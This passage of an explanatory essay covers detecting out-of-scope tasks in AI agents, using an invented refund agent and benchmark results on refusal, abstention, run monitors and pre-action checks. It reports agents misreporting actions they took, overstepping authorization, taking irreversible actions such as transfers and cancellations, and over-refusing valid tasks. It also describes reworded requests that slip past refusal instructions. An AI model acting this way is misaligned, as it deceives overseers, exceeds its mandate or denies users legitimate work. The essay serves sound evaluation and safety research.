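The weak result for embeddings suggests that similarity alone may be a poor way for a shop to check requests against its scope statement. The 99% result is probably too optimistic for real traffic because the same model generated the training and test requests. The classifier also performed well on requests generated by other language models, but it caught only 68% to 83% of the harmful or manipulative requests in four outside collections.

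A classifier also has a validated scope. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control* takes a list of allowed and disallowed topics and labels the latest message on-topic or off-topic. NVIDIA trained it on nine domains, including banking, travel and legal questions, and recommends testing it thoroughly on any others. Online shopping isn't one of the nine, so the invented shop would need to test the filter before relying on it. NVIDIA's newer *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* accepts a policy that the developer writes. A useful list of validated refunds would be a very specific policy, and NVIDIA warns in the model's documentation that performance might degrade on such policies.

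### Telling the model to refuse

Instructed refusal needs no extra software, but it works well for some models and badly for others. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The study set up each model as 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments. The system prompts described the assistant's role, listed allowed and forbidden requests, and included a standard refusal and examples.

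Each assistant received valid questions, 3,351 plainly off-topic factual questions, and versions of those off-topic questions reworded to look related to its job. Three large models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, failed to refuse an average of 12.24% of the plain off-topic questions and 82.96% of the reworded ones. (The paper's introduction gives 70.72% for the reworded questions, but its results table shows that this is the increase in percentage points.) Across the 12 models in the main results table, the average failure rates in English were about 30% for the plain off-topic questions and 74% for the reworded ones.

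The 30% figure is more relevant to a shop whose customers have no reason to disguise their requests, while the reworded questions matter more where people want to misuse an assistant. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers even a harmless forbidden question has lost control of its limits. That seems too strong for a stray arithmetic question, but their argument is a fair reason not to use the same instruction to protect payments.

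Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score. If $A$ is the share of valid questions that a model accepts, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of plain and reworded off-topic questions that it refuses, then

$$R = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of valid questions and refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of reworded ones, so

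$$R = \frac{99.32 + 28.70}{2} = 64.01, \qquad S = \frac{2 \times 99.05 \times 64.01}{99.05 + 64.01} = 77.77$$

$S$ is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs and so penalises a weak result. But the first step has already averaged 28.70 with a higher figure to get 64.01. A harmonic mean of all three figures would be about 54.5.

Mistral 24B scored 79.96, only two points more, but it refused 76.44% of the reworded questions and accepted only 73.14% of the valid ones. A shop choosing between these models would need the three separate figures, because Mistral would turn away more than a quarter of honest customers, while the other model would let through most disguised requests.

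Lei and colleagues also tested some closed models from 2025, which have since been replaced. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both plain and reworded off-topic questions, while GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain ones and 63% of the reworded ones. By contrast, *Steering to Say No* (2026) found that models that handle images and text often refused almost no out-of-scope questions, despite a prompt telling them to. Delcourt and colleagues also found prompts fragile on two small Llama models, whereas simple classifiers on the models' internal activations distinguished science and technology questions from others with over 90% accuracy.

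A reminder placed after the user's question can help a lot. Lei and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to focus on its system prompt before responding:

| Model | Valid questions accepted, before and after | Reworded questions refused, before and after | Combined score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% | 54 → 95 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% | 65 → 92 |
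| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% | 89 → 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% | 80 → 71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% | 64 → 51 |

For Llama, a one-sentence instruction removed most of the problem with almost no downside. The same instruction made Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite refuse a large share of valid questions. Another instruction, to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, raised Llama's score to 77 and GPT-5's to 92 but lowered Gemma's to about 58. Developers should therefore test either instruction on valid requests as well as off-topic ones, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

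A refusal instruction can also weaken during a conversation. In the test of a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered one reworded question. The shop could avoid this by screening each request in a separate session, as long as it includes the context needed to understand a message such as "yes, all of them".

### A mathematical bound on off-topic answers

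The filters above come with measured success rates but no guarantee against a new way of wording a request. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a guarantee of a limited kind. Their method, VALID, uses the main language model and a much smaller "guide" model trained only on text from the intended domain:

1. The main model drafts a response.
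2. The guide computes how probable that response is as a piece of text from the domain, without reading the user's request.
3. The system returns the response if the main model's probability for it isn't too many times higher than the guide's.
4. Otherwise the main model drafts another. After $T$ failed attempts, the system abstains.

Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the main model's probability of giving response $y$ to request $x$, and let $G(y)$ be the guide's probability for $y$. If the response has $N$ tokens, the system accepts it when

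$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where the developer chooses $k$. An accepted response therefore has $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. Each attempt returns $y$ with at most this probability, so over $T$ attempts the whole system, $M$, satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \, T \, G(y)$$

The request $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds however a user words the request.

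In an invented example with $k = 5$ and $T = 1$, an off-topic response has 20 tokens, and the guide gives each one a probability of 1 in 1,000. The bound is $2^{100} \times 10^{-60}$, or about $10^{-30}$. For an on-topic response, also 20 tokens long, whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10, the formula gives about $10^{10}$. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound does not restrict that response.

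A tighter bound also blocks more correct answers. Emde and colleagues tested a medical question-answering system built on Llama-3-8B that got 73.4% of the questions in a standard benchmark right without the filter. The share of questions with a correct answer that the filter accepted was 66.7% when they set the bound at $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic response in their test set, and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$.

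The bound applies to each off-topic response separately, so 100,000 different off-topic responses, each with a probability of $10^{-5}$, could together make the system go off topic every time. Emde and colleagues explain that bounding the total probability is impractical because nobody can list all the unwanted responses, so they certify a finite sample of them.

The guide also can't detect whether a response fits the request. In Emde and colleagues' example, a guide trained on tax advice might accept "Once a year" whether the question is about tax reports or how often to shower, even though the answer is sensible only for tax reports. In the shop's case, a guide trained on refund messages would assign a high probability to "I have refunded €60 to your card", whether or not €60 was the right amount. The certificate also covers only the text the agent writes, not the refunds it makes through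 the payment tool.

### On-topic requests that nobody tested

Even a perfect topic filter would miss most of the invented shop's difficult requests:

| Request to the invented refund agent | On topic? | In validated scope? | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a history essay | No | No | Any working topic filter |
| Refund a €60 kettle paid for by card | Yes | Yes | – |
| Refund an order split between card and gift card | Yes | No, untested | The payment method in the order record |
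| Return part of a discounted bundle | Yes | No, the agent failed 22 of 40 tests | The bundle in the order record |
| "Refund all orders like this", which matches 300 orders | Yes | No, far larger than any test | The number of matching orders |

Suppose 80 of the shop's next 1,000 requests are outside the validated scope, of which 20 are off-topic and 60 are unusual refunds. A topic filter that never made a mistake would catch only the 20 off-topic requests, or 25% of the 80, even though it would detect 100% of the questions in an off-topic benchmark.

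The Alan Turing Institute's *Out-of-Domain Detection* gives an example from insurance. A system trained on standard claims should send specialist adjusters any claims that arise from natural disasters or suggest a new kind of fraud. A filter that checks only whether a message is about insurance would let these claims through.

Training a classifier on finer categories, such as separate intents for split payments and bundles, would not help much, because customers often don't mention details that are in the order record. A topic filter is still useful before the shop's code checks that record, because some requests, such as one for a history essay, have no order to look up.

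## Noticing during execution that a task has left the scope

An agent knows only part of its task when it starts. It learns the rest from the records it opens and the results its tools return, and its own actions change what remains to be done. A chemist, by contrast, can judge only once whether a molecule is inside a toxicity model's domain, because the structure is complete before the model runs and the prediction doesn't change the molecule.

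Suppose a customer of the invented shop wants €45 back for a lamp bought by card. The order record shows one item, one card and euros, and ten sampled plans agree, so the request passes every check described so far. When the agent tries to issue the refund, the payment tool returns an error because the card has expired. The agent can still credit the customer's gift-card balance, which the shop's policy allows. But no test covered refunding a card purchase this way, so a task that started inside the validated scope is now outside it.

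*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons for stopping by the least information an agent needs to notice them. Some reasons are visible in the request, some only when the agent compares the request with its list of tools, and some only in the results the tools return. In the paper's benchmark, 97 of 263 task pairs are of the last kind, so screening requests could not catch them.

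### Signals to compare with earlier runs

To monitor a run, the shop needs the full log and outcome of each of its 500 tests. It can then compare the run in progress with runs that succeeded.

| Signal | Invented refund run that should raise an alarm | Weakness of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 15 tool calls on an order for which the agent planned 6 | It may appear only after the payment |
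| Tools used, and their order | A gift-card credit after a failed card payment | Some in-scope runs also take unusual routes |
| Errors | Three failed payments in a row | A single timeout is common and harmless |
| Conflicting evidence | The customer has returned the item, but the order record shows no return | Somebody has to list which records should agree |
| Growing consequences | The twentieth €100 refund in one session | Each refund looks ordinary on its own |
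| Length of the session | The software has replaced the history with a summary | The agent may still carry on correctly |

A simple rule is enough for some of these signals. If none of the 386 single-item refunds that the agent got right included a gift-card credit after a failed card payment, then at most about 0.8% of such runs would include one, with 95% confidence. The shop can stop every run that includes such a credit and expect few false alarms. The rule has to describe coarse patterns, because nearly every long run would look new if the rule compared exact sequences of calls.

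Other signals build up slowly, and a cumulative sum can catch them:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

Here $z_t$ measures how unusual step $t$ is, in standard deviations above the average for the reference runs, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If $\kappa$ is 0.5 and every step is one standard deviation above average, the sum grows by 0.5 a step and reaches 6 after 12 steps, although no single step is very unusual. In an ordinary run, the sum keeps falling back towards zero.

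Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors of this type and fitted them only to healthy runs. The monitors use each step's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the tool call. In many of the test runs, Dubey introduced a fault partway through, such as a loop or a corrupted tool result. A monitor that accumulates evidence across steps detected more of these faults than one that used the Mahalanobis distance of single steps. The difference was 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the fault, and 40 points when at least nine did. The invented refund agent averages eight calls, so it would probably gain little from accumulating evidence.

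The monitors also depended heavily on the model they were fitted to. Dubey calibrated one on runs of a small Qwen model and applied it to a small Llama model doing matched tasks. The monitor ranked the Llama runs about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.527) and flagged 75% of the healthy ones. Recalibrating it on Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A team that changes its model therefore has to collect new reference logs as well as new test results.

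The main monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the data set, but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. For some faults, a simple program worked better than a statistical monitor. One program, which recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. For refunds, the equivalent is the code suggested earlier that compares each payment with the price on the order.

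A general measure of how unusual a run looks would take less work to set up, but little evidence supports it. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found similarity searches on off-the-shelf embeddings insufficient because they don't capture the structure of a valid plan. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models struggle to tell abnormal runs from normal ones. Both papers propose a specialised model, so their comparisons may be biased against the alternatives. Still, the result for embeddings fits the earlier evidence that word vectors and topic filters don't capture what makes a task hard.

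### How often agents stop by themselves

The agent already reads every tool result, so using it as the monitor would add the least overhead. AgentAbstain tests how well this works. It has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks that differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the data. The agent should do one task in each pair, and refuse or ask on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that decides at random gets at most 25%.

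The tasks run in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools in total. For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, such as sending an email. A language model then judges whether the agent refused or asked a question in its final message. Three of the researchers labelled 200 of these messages, and their majority label differed from the model's on only four.

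Liu and colleagues tested 17 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B
- **Anthropic:** Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7
- **Google:** Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- **Other open-weight models:** DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5

On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, a statistical tie, but the two made different mistakes. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and 65.4% of those where it should abstain, and Opus on 76.5% and 79.0%. The combined score doesn't show this difference, though a shop that pays out money would probably prefer Opus's pattern.

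The benchmark has eight reasons for abstaining. The last column of the table averages the published results over the 17 models, and the refunds are invented:

| Reason to abstain | Invented refund example | When the agent can notice | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | The customer wants a bank transfer, but the agent can pay only to cards and gift cards | Before starting | 67% |
| Failed tool | The policy lookup returns an error every time | During the run | 56% |
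| Newly discovered risk | A note on the order says that a fraud inquiry is open | During the run | 55% |
| Missing detail | "Refund my order", from a customer with two orders | Before starting | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out my order" | Before starting | 39% |
| High stakes without justification | "Refund all orders like this" | Before starting | 36% |
| Contradictory instructions | "Refund the full €60, but no more than €20" | Before starting | 33% |
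| Conflicting evidence | The customer has returned the item, but the order record shows no return | During the run | 28% |

The kind of problem was a better predictor of difficulty than when it became visible. A missing or failed tool is hard to overlook because the agent can't make the call it needs. To notice conflicting evidence, the agent has to compare two results that each look fine. In one task, location records put a person in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which is implausible on foot. None of the models whose runs the annotators describe questioned this. Some accepted the result of a checking tool that used only timestamps, and others explained the gap away.

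This ranking is a problem for scope monitoring. When the hypothetical agent refunds an order in yen, its tools work, the request is clear and the records match, so the agent would see no sign during the run that it multiplies yen amounts by 100.

For the three problems that appear only during a run, Liu and colleagues also located the point at which the warning became visible:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
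|---|---|
| Abstained | 62.6% |
| Saw the warning in a tool result and went ahead | 27.6% |
| Never came across the warning | 8.6% |
| Acted before the warning could appear | 1.2% |

The agent had therefore seen the warning in 74% of the failures ($27.6/37.4$). This is encouraging for external monitors, which could have used the evidence in the log. It also suggests that giving agents more information would not fix most of these failures. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) similarly reports that agents rarely stop querying a source they have judged useless.

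In some failures, the agent did damage before it noticed anything wrong. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account, and only the low balance in the simulation prevented the transfer. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the critical action and then told the user that it had not. A monitor that checks only the agent's final message would record those runs as safe.

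Telling models to be careful helped some and harmed others, much as reminders to refuse did in the tests of off-topic questions. Liu and colleagues told three models to check each request for problems and to stop if they found any. Gemini 3 Flash's share of correct pairs rose from 40% to 63%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 37% to 58%. Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 59% to 51% because it began to refuse many tasks it should have done.

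AgentAbstain leaves out long tasks in which risk builds up gradually, and nothing in its environments changes unless the agent changes it. In a real shop, a clerk might refund an order while the agent is working on it. The scores may therefore overstate how well agents would perform on long jobs in live systems.

### Impossible tasks and newer models

Liu and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Luo, Wen and Wang, *Agentic Abstention* (2026), which adapted existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering to make some tasks impossible. Some requests were vague or assumed something false, and in other tasks the environment lacked the item to buy or something the job required. The study measured whether agents stopped and how soon. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) adds that the study classified each outcome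 as timely, delayed or failed abstention.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *HERA*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, that agents often failed to recognise that they should stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* notes that the original study gave agents a fixed search budget, which acts as a deadline. Some agents may therefore have stopped because they were running out of searches, without recognising that the task was impossible.

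*HERA* tests newer models on a benchmark of 60 pairs in which the request stays the same but a change to the environment makes it impossible. The researchers also had a program repeatedly revise the software around the model, including its prompts, memory and control logic, in response to failures on separate training tasks.

| Agent | Possible tasks completed | Correct abstentions on impossible tasks | Both right |
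|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, basic software | 68.3% | 61.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, revised software | 76.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra, basic software | – | – | 70.0% |

The 70.0% can't be compared directly with the 59.5% in AgentAbstain because the tasks differ. It also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points because it is based on only 60 pairs. GPT-6-Astra clearly did better than the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna in the same software, but it still got about three in ten pairs wrong.

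The revised software raised abstention by an average of 15.3 percentage points on 19 other models, without any tuning for them. This is a strong reason to validate the model and its software together, since changing the software may affect how often the agent stops as much as changing the model would.

### Checks before steps that cannot be undone

Two of the invented agent's four tools only read information, and the other two send money and write to customers. The shop should have the agent finish all its reading first, then check the run just before it pays and again just before it writes to a customer. The agents that cancelled a flight before looking for a replacement acted before they had finished reading.

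Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, put such checks into a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Before each call, the program asks three questions:

1. **Are all the required details there?** If a field is missing, the agent asks the user for it.
2. **Can the program confirm the current state?** It queries the system up to five times, and hands the case to a person if it gets no clear answer.
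3. **Has the user approved this action?** For actions with serious consequences, a separate language model reads the conversation and decides. It can't see the agent's reasoning, so a text that misleads the agent is less likely to mislead the check.

They tested this on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and the running of computer systems. In 120 of them, something essential was missing and the agent should have paused. The other 24 were matched versions in which the user had supplied what was missing. The seven models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) and Meta (Llama 3.1 8B). The table gives the lowest and highest results among them:

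| Set-up | Hazardous actions blocked | Authorised scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 51–80% | 25–92% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 63–83% | 4–83% |
| Three checks before each call | 87.5–91% | 75–92% |

With instructions alone, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised scenarios, down from 19 without them. The checks avoided this drop, and six of the seven models completed more authorised scenarios with the checks than without any safeguards. Llama was the exception, falling from 22 to 18.

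The figures for authorised scenarios are rough because there were so few scenarios. A model that completes 18 of 24 could have a true completion rate anywhere from about 53% to 90%. The blocking rate may slightly understate how well the program works. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think the rate levelled off partly because in some scenarios the agent refused by itself, without calling a tool that the program could block.

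Workarounds need a separate check because, as Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another*, an agent can keep a legitimate goal while its workarounds take it beyond what the user authorised. Soto proposes that the surrounding system authorise the work again whenever the task changes materially. In the lamp example, this happens when the refund switches from the card to the gift-card balance. That is also the time to check whether the shop has ever tested such a refund.

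The 19.2% overstepping rate mentioned earlier comes from a benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0%, against 21.6% in the other runs). The benchmark measures whether agents stay within what the user has authorized, so an agent could score perfectly and still attempt kinds of refund it was never tested on.

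### Adding a check for distance

None of these studies measures how far a task is from the tasks on which the agent was validated. AgentAbstain's pairs resemble activity cliffs, because changing one detail turns a task the agent should do into one it should refuse. Most distance measures would place the two versions close together. Doing well on the benchmark would be useful evidence that an agent notices such details, but not that it recognises unfamiliar work.

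The gift-card credit for the lamp would pass all three of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's checks, because the agent knows the amount and the account, the order record confirms the purchase, and the customer may well have agreed to the credit. The invented shop therefore needs a fourth check, which updates the task description with information from the run just before the payment. It then compares the current payment method, the amount and the number of calls so far with the reference set. The set contains no tests of card purchases refunded to a gift card, so the check stops the payment and triggers the shop's procedure for flagged tasks.

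Dubey's monitors come closest to this, because they compare each step with healthy runs. But they flag runs that are going wrong, and an agent can carry out an untested task smoothly. The yen refund, for example, would produce a healthy-looking run.

### How repeated checks raise the false alarm rate

If the shop checks a run after each of 20 steps at the 1% level, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

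$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

so 18% of in-scope runs would stop for no good reason. Long runs suffer most, since the figure is about 8% for a run with 8 checks. In practice the checks are rarely independent, because a run that looks odd at one step usually looks odd at the next. The true rate is then often lower than 18%, and it can't exceed $20 \times 1\%$, or 20%, however the checks are related.

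To keep the rate for the whole run at 5% under any dependence, the shop can divide the 5% among the checks. Each of the 20 then gets 0.25%. The smallest p-value a conformal test can give with $n$ calibration cases is $1/(n+1)$, so the shop needs

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le 0.0025, \qquad n \ge 399$$

The invented shop has only 199 calibration refunds, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.005. A detector that runs 20 checks, each at the 0.0025 level, would therefore never raise an alarm.

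The shop can avoid this problem by checking less often or by setting one threshold for the whole run:

| Plan for a 5% false alarm rate per run | Level of each check | Calibration runs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| A check after each of 20 steps | 0.25% | 399 |
| One check before the payment and one before the message | 2.5% | 39 |
| One check before the payment | 5% | 19 |
| One threshold for the highest score in the run | 5% for the whole run | 19 |

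The last plan follows *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which records the highest score that each successful calibration run reached at any step and sets the threshold from those maxima. A new run crosses the threshold at some step if and only if its own maximum does, so the shop makes only one comparison per run, even though it checks the score after every step. As with a single score per task, only whole runs have to be exchangeable.

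Sadhuka and colleagues also protect the user against an unlucky calibration set. With probability $1-\delta$, the true false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, provided that the number of successful calibration runs is at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, this is 59 runs. Ruling out a 5% failure rate also takes 59 tests with no failures, because the formula is the same.

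A threshold for the highest score in a run is harder to cross than a threshold for a single check. If each step's score followed a standard normal distribution and the steps were independent, a single check at the 5% level would flag scores above 1.64, while the threshold for the highest of 20 scores would be 2.80. An out-of-scope run that raised the score to 2.2 just before payment would trigger the single check but stay below the whole-run threshold. For refunds, one check before the payment therefore seems better than constant monitoring, with simple rules to catch obvious problems such as repeated errors. Constant monitoring is more useful for agents that can do damage at almost any step.

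The choice of score also matters more when the threshold is based on each run's maximum score. A count of the calls so far always peaks at the end of a run, so its threshold would reflect the longest calibration runs and be useless early on. The shop should score each step against the same point in reference runs, taken from tests that it keeps out of the calibration set.

*E-valuator* learns a new score from how the sequence of scores differs between successful and failed runs. It detected more failures than simpler thresholds across six data sets and three agents. It worked with a few hundred labelled runs, but only 14 of the invented shop's 400 single-item refunds failed, which is very little to learn from.

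A correctly calibrated monitor can still fail to raise any alarms if its score is too coarse. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set a false alarm limit of 10% for 48 trained monitors, and 25 of them raised no alarm on any test run. Their scores had only a few levels, and so many successful runs reached the highest level that any threshold within the limit had to lie above it. The same would happen if the shop scored a run as having no errors, one error, or two or more, and 6% of its successful runs had at least two. With a 5% limit on false alarms, no threshold on that score could flag any run. Combining the number of errors with the number of calls and the amount at stake would give a finer score. On a benchmark of conversational agents where the score worked, one *PrefixGuard* configuration caught 84% of failures with a 9% false alarm rate.

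## Testing whether the detector works

Before relying on a detector, the hypothetical shop needs to know whether tasks the detector accepts succeed more often than tasks it flags, and whether the difference is large enough to justify the work of handling the flagged ones.

### Failure rate against acceptance share

The shop already has numbers for one detector, the comparison of ten sampled plans. It can sort its 500 tests by how much the plans disagree, then calculate the failure rate among accepted tests for each possible threshold:

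| Tests the detector accepts (invented) | Acceptance share | Failures among them | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 40 of 500 | 8.0% |
| At most two plans differ from the largest group | 95% | 29 of 475 | 6.1% |
| All ten plans are the same | 84% | 18 of 420 | 4.3% |

Researchers plot these numbers as a risk–coverage curve, where coverage is the acceptance share. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the curve to identifying molecules, uses random rejection as its baseline. Random rejection gives a flat line at the overall error rate, here 8%. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 40 failures and accept the other 92% of tests.

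*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that two detectors can be compared only when they accept the same share of tasks. A detector that accepts 60% of tasks with a 3% failure rate may be no better than one that accepts more tasks and has a higher failure rate, because the second might also reach 3% if it accepted only 60%.

Whether it is worth flagging 80 tests to get from 8% to 4.3% depends on what a mistake costs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores the trade-off as

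$$U = \frac{(1-\tau)\,C - \tau E}{N}$$

where $C$ and $E$ are the numbers of accepted tasks that succeed and fail, $N$ is the number of all tasks, and $\tau$ is the success rate at which accepting a task breaks even. A system that accepts nothing scores zero. If $\tau$ is 0.9, a failure costs nine times what a success gains, and the three rows of the table score 0.020, 0.037 and 0.048, so the strictest threshold is best. If $\tau$ is 0.5, they score 0.420, 0.417 and 0.384, and the shop should accept everything. The same detector can therefore be worth using for payouts but not for drafts that a clerk will read anyway.

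### What AUROC leaves out

The plan comparison has an AUROC of 0.72 on the 500 tests, counting ties as half. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but the shop will use only one. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model answered science exam questions and then checked its own answers. Compared with a score based on the average probability of the answer's words, self-checking moderately reduced the error rate, from 37% to 27%, when the system accepted 80% of questions. For a user who tolerates 10% errors, self-checking made the system usable by raising the share of questions it could accept from 1% to 46%.

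AUROC also ignores how often the agent fails. The area under the risk–coverage curve accounts for this, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this metric gives too much weight to the failures the system was most confident about. With 500 tests, a failure on the task ranked safest adds about ten times as much to the area as a failure on a task ranked in the middle. The paper's alternative metric divides undetected failures by all tasks instead of accepted tasks, which reduces the ratio to two. The change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of six data sets.

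A detector can get a high AUROC on agent runs from trivial information. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state at each step how likely its run was to succeed. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, its AUROC rose to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. In live runs, the step number alone did no better than chance when Hathidara compared only the first three steps, where a warning would be most useful.

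The invented shop has the same problem, because 30 of its 40 failures were in the half of the tests with the most tool calls. Predicting failure only from which half a test is in gives an AUROC of 0.64. The shop should therefore compare the AUROC of 0.72 for sampled plans with 0.64 instead of 0.5.

Better calibration can be equally trivial. In the live runs, the average gap between the confidence Hathidara's agent stated and its actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but no better at telling their successes from their failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. The models generally improved at this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, including refunds.

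Errors in the answer key can also make a detector look worse than it is. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks, the agents' confidence looked much more accurate, because confident, correct solutions were no longer marked wrong. If a detector looks poor, the shop should check its graders before replacing the detector.

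### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund tasks a month, of which 200 are out of scope. Its detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%:

| Invented month | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Out of scope | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms are right, or about one in four. If $\pi$ is the share of tasks that are out of scope, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

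$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

AUROC, $d$ and $f$ do not depend on $\pi$, so you can't see the problem in any of them. If half the tasks in a test set were out of scope, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In a month with only 20 out-of-scope tasks, 3% would be correct.

The detector may still be worth using if only one alarm in four is right. If a clerk's check costs €5, the 650 checks cost €3,250, or about €20 for each out-of-scope task caught. Even if the agent would have handled half of those 160 tasks correctly, the shop pays about €41 to prevent each failure, which is worthwhile if a typical wrong payout loses €100. To make half the alarms right, the shop would need to cut the false alarm rate to 1.6% without losing any detections, but a stricter threshold usually loses some.

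The shop can't easily measure its detection rate from ordinary traffic. A random sample of 500 accepted tasks would contain only about two of the 40 out-of-scope tasks that the detector missed. The shop therefore has to build a test set of out-of-scope tasks.

### Withholding whole groups of tasks

The existing tests are the easiest source of out-of-scope tasks for testing the detector. The shop can remove all 40 bundle refunds from the reference set, switch off the written rule that excludes bundles, recalibrate the detector, and count how many of the 40 it flags. The shop can then do the same with all foreign-currency orders, all requests from certain customers, or all tasks that used a certain tool. The agent doesn't have to repeat any work, because its results are already on record and it learned nothing from the reference set.

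The shop has to withhold whole groups. If it withheld ten bundles at random, those ten would look familiar because the other 30 would still be in the reference set. Chemists have studied this problem closely because research programmes tend to produce long series of near-identical molecules.

Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, compared four ways of dividing 33,118 molecules tested on cancer cells. The average Tanimoto similarity between a test molecule and the nearest training molecule was:

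- 0.72 for a random split;
- 0.63 for a scaffold split, which keeps molecules with the same core structure together;
- 0.42 for Butina clustering, which groups molecules with similar fingerprints;
- 0.38 for UMAP clustering, which compresses the fingerprints before grouping them.

Scaffold splits are popular but barely harder than random ones, because they treat two molecular cores as different even if they differ by a single atom, as benzene and pyridine do. The shop would make the same mistake if it split its tests by product, because refunding a toaster is hardly a new kind of task for an agent tested on refunding kettles.

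The choice of split also changed which model looked best. On one cell line, under the random split, 97 of a random forest's 100 top-ranked molecules were active, compared with 94 for a neural network called GEM. Under the UMAP split, the random forest dropped to 43 and GEM to 67.

Time can be an even harder test. Almendra and Falcao (2026), in *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, predicted which compounds act strongly on 14 human proteins. They measured success by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance:

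| Test compounds | Typical similarity to the nearest training compound | Score in cross-validation | Score on the test compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The same, without close relatives of training compounds | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| The most recently published | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| The most recent, without close relatives | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

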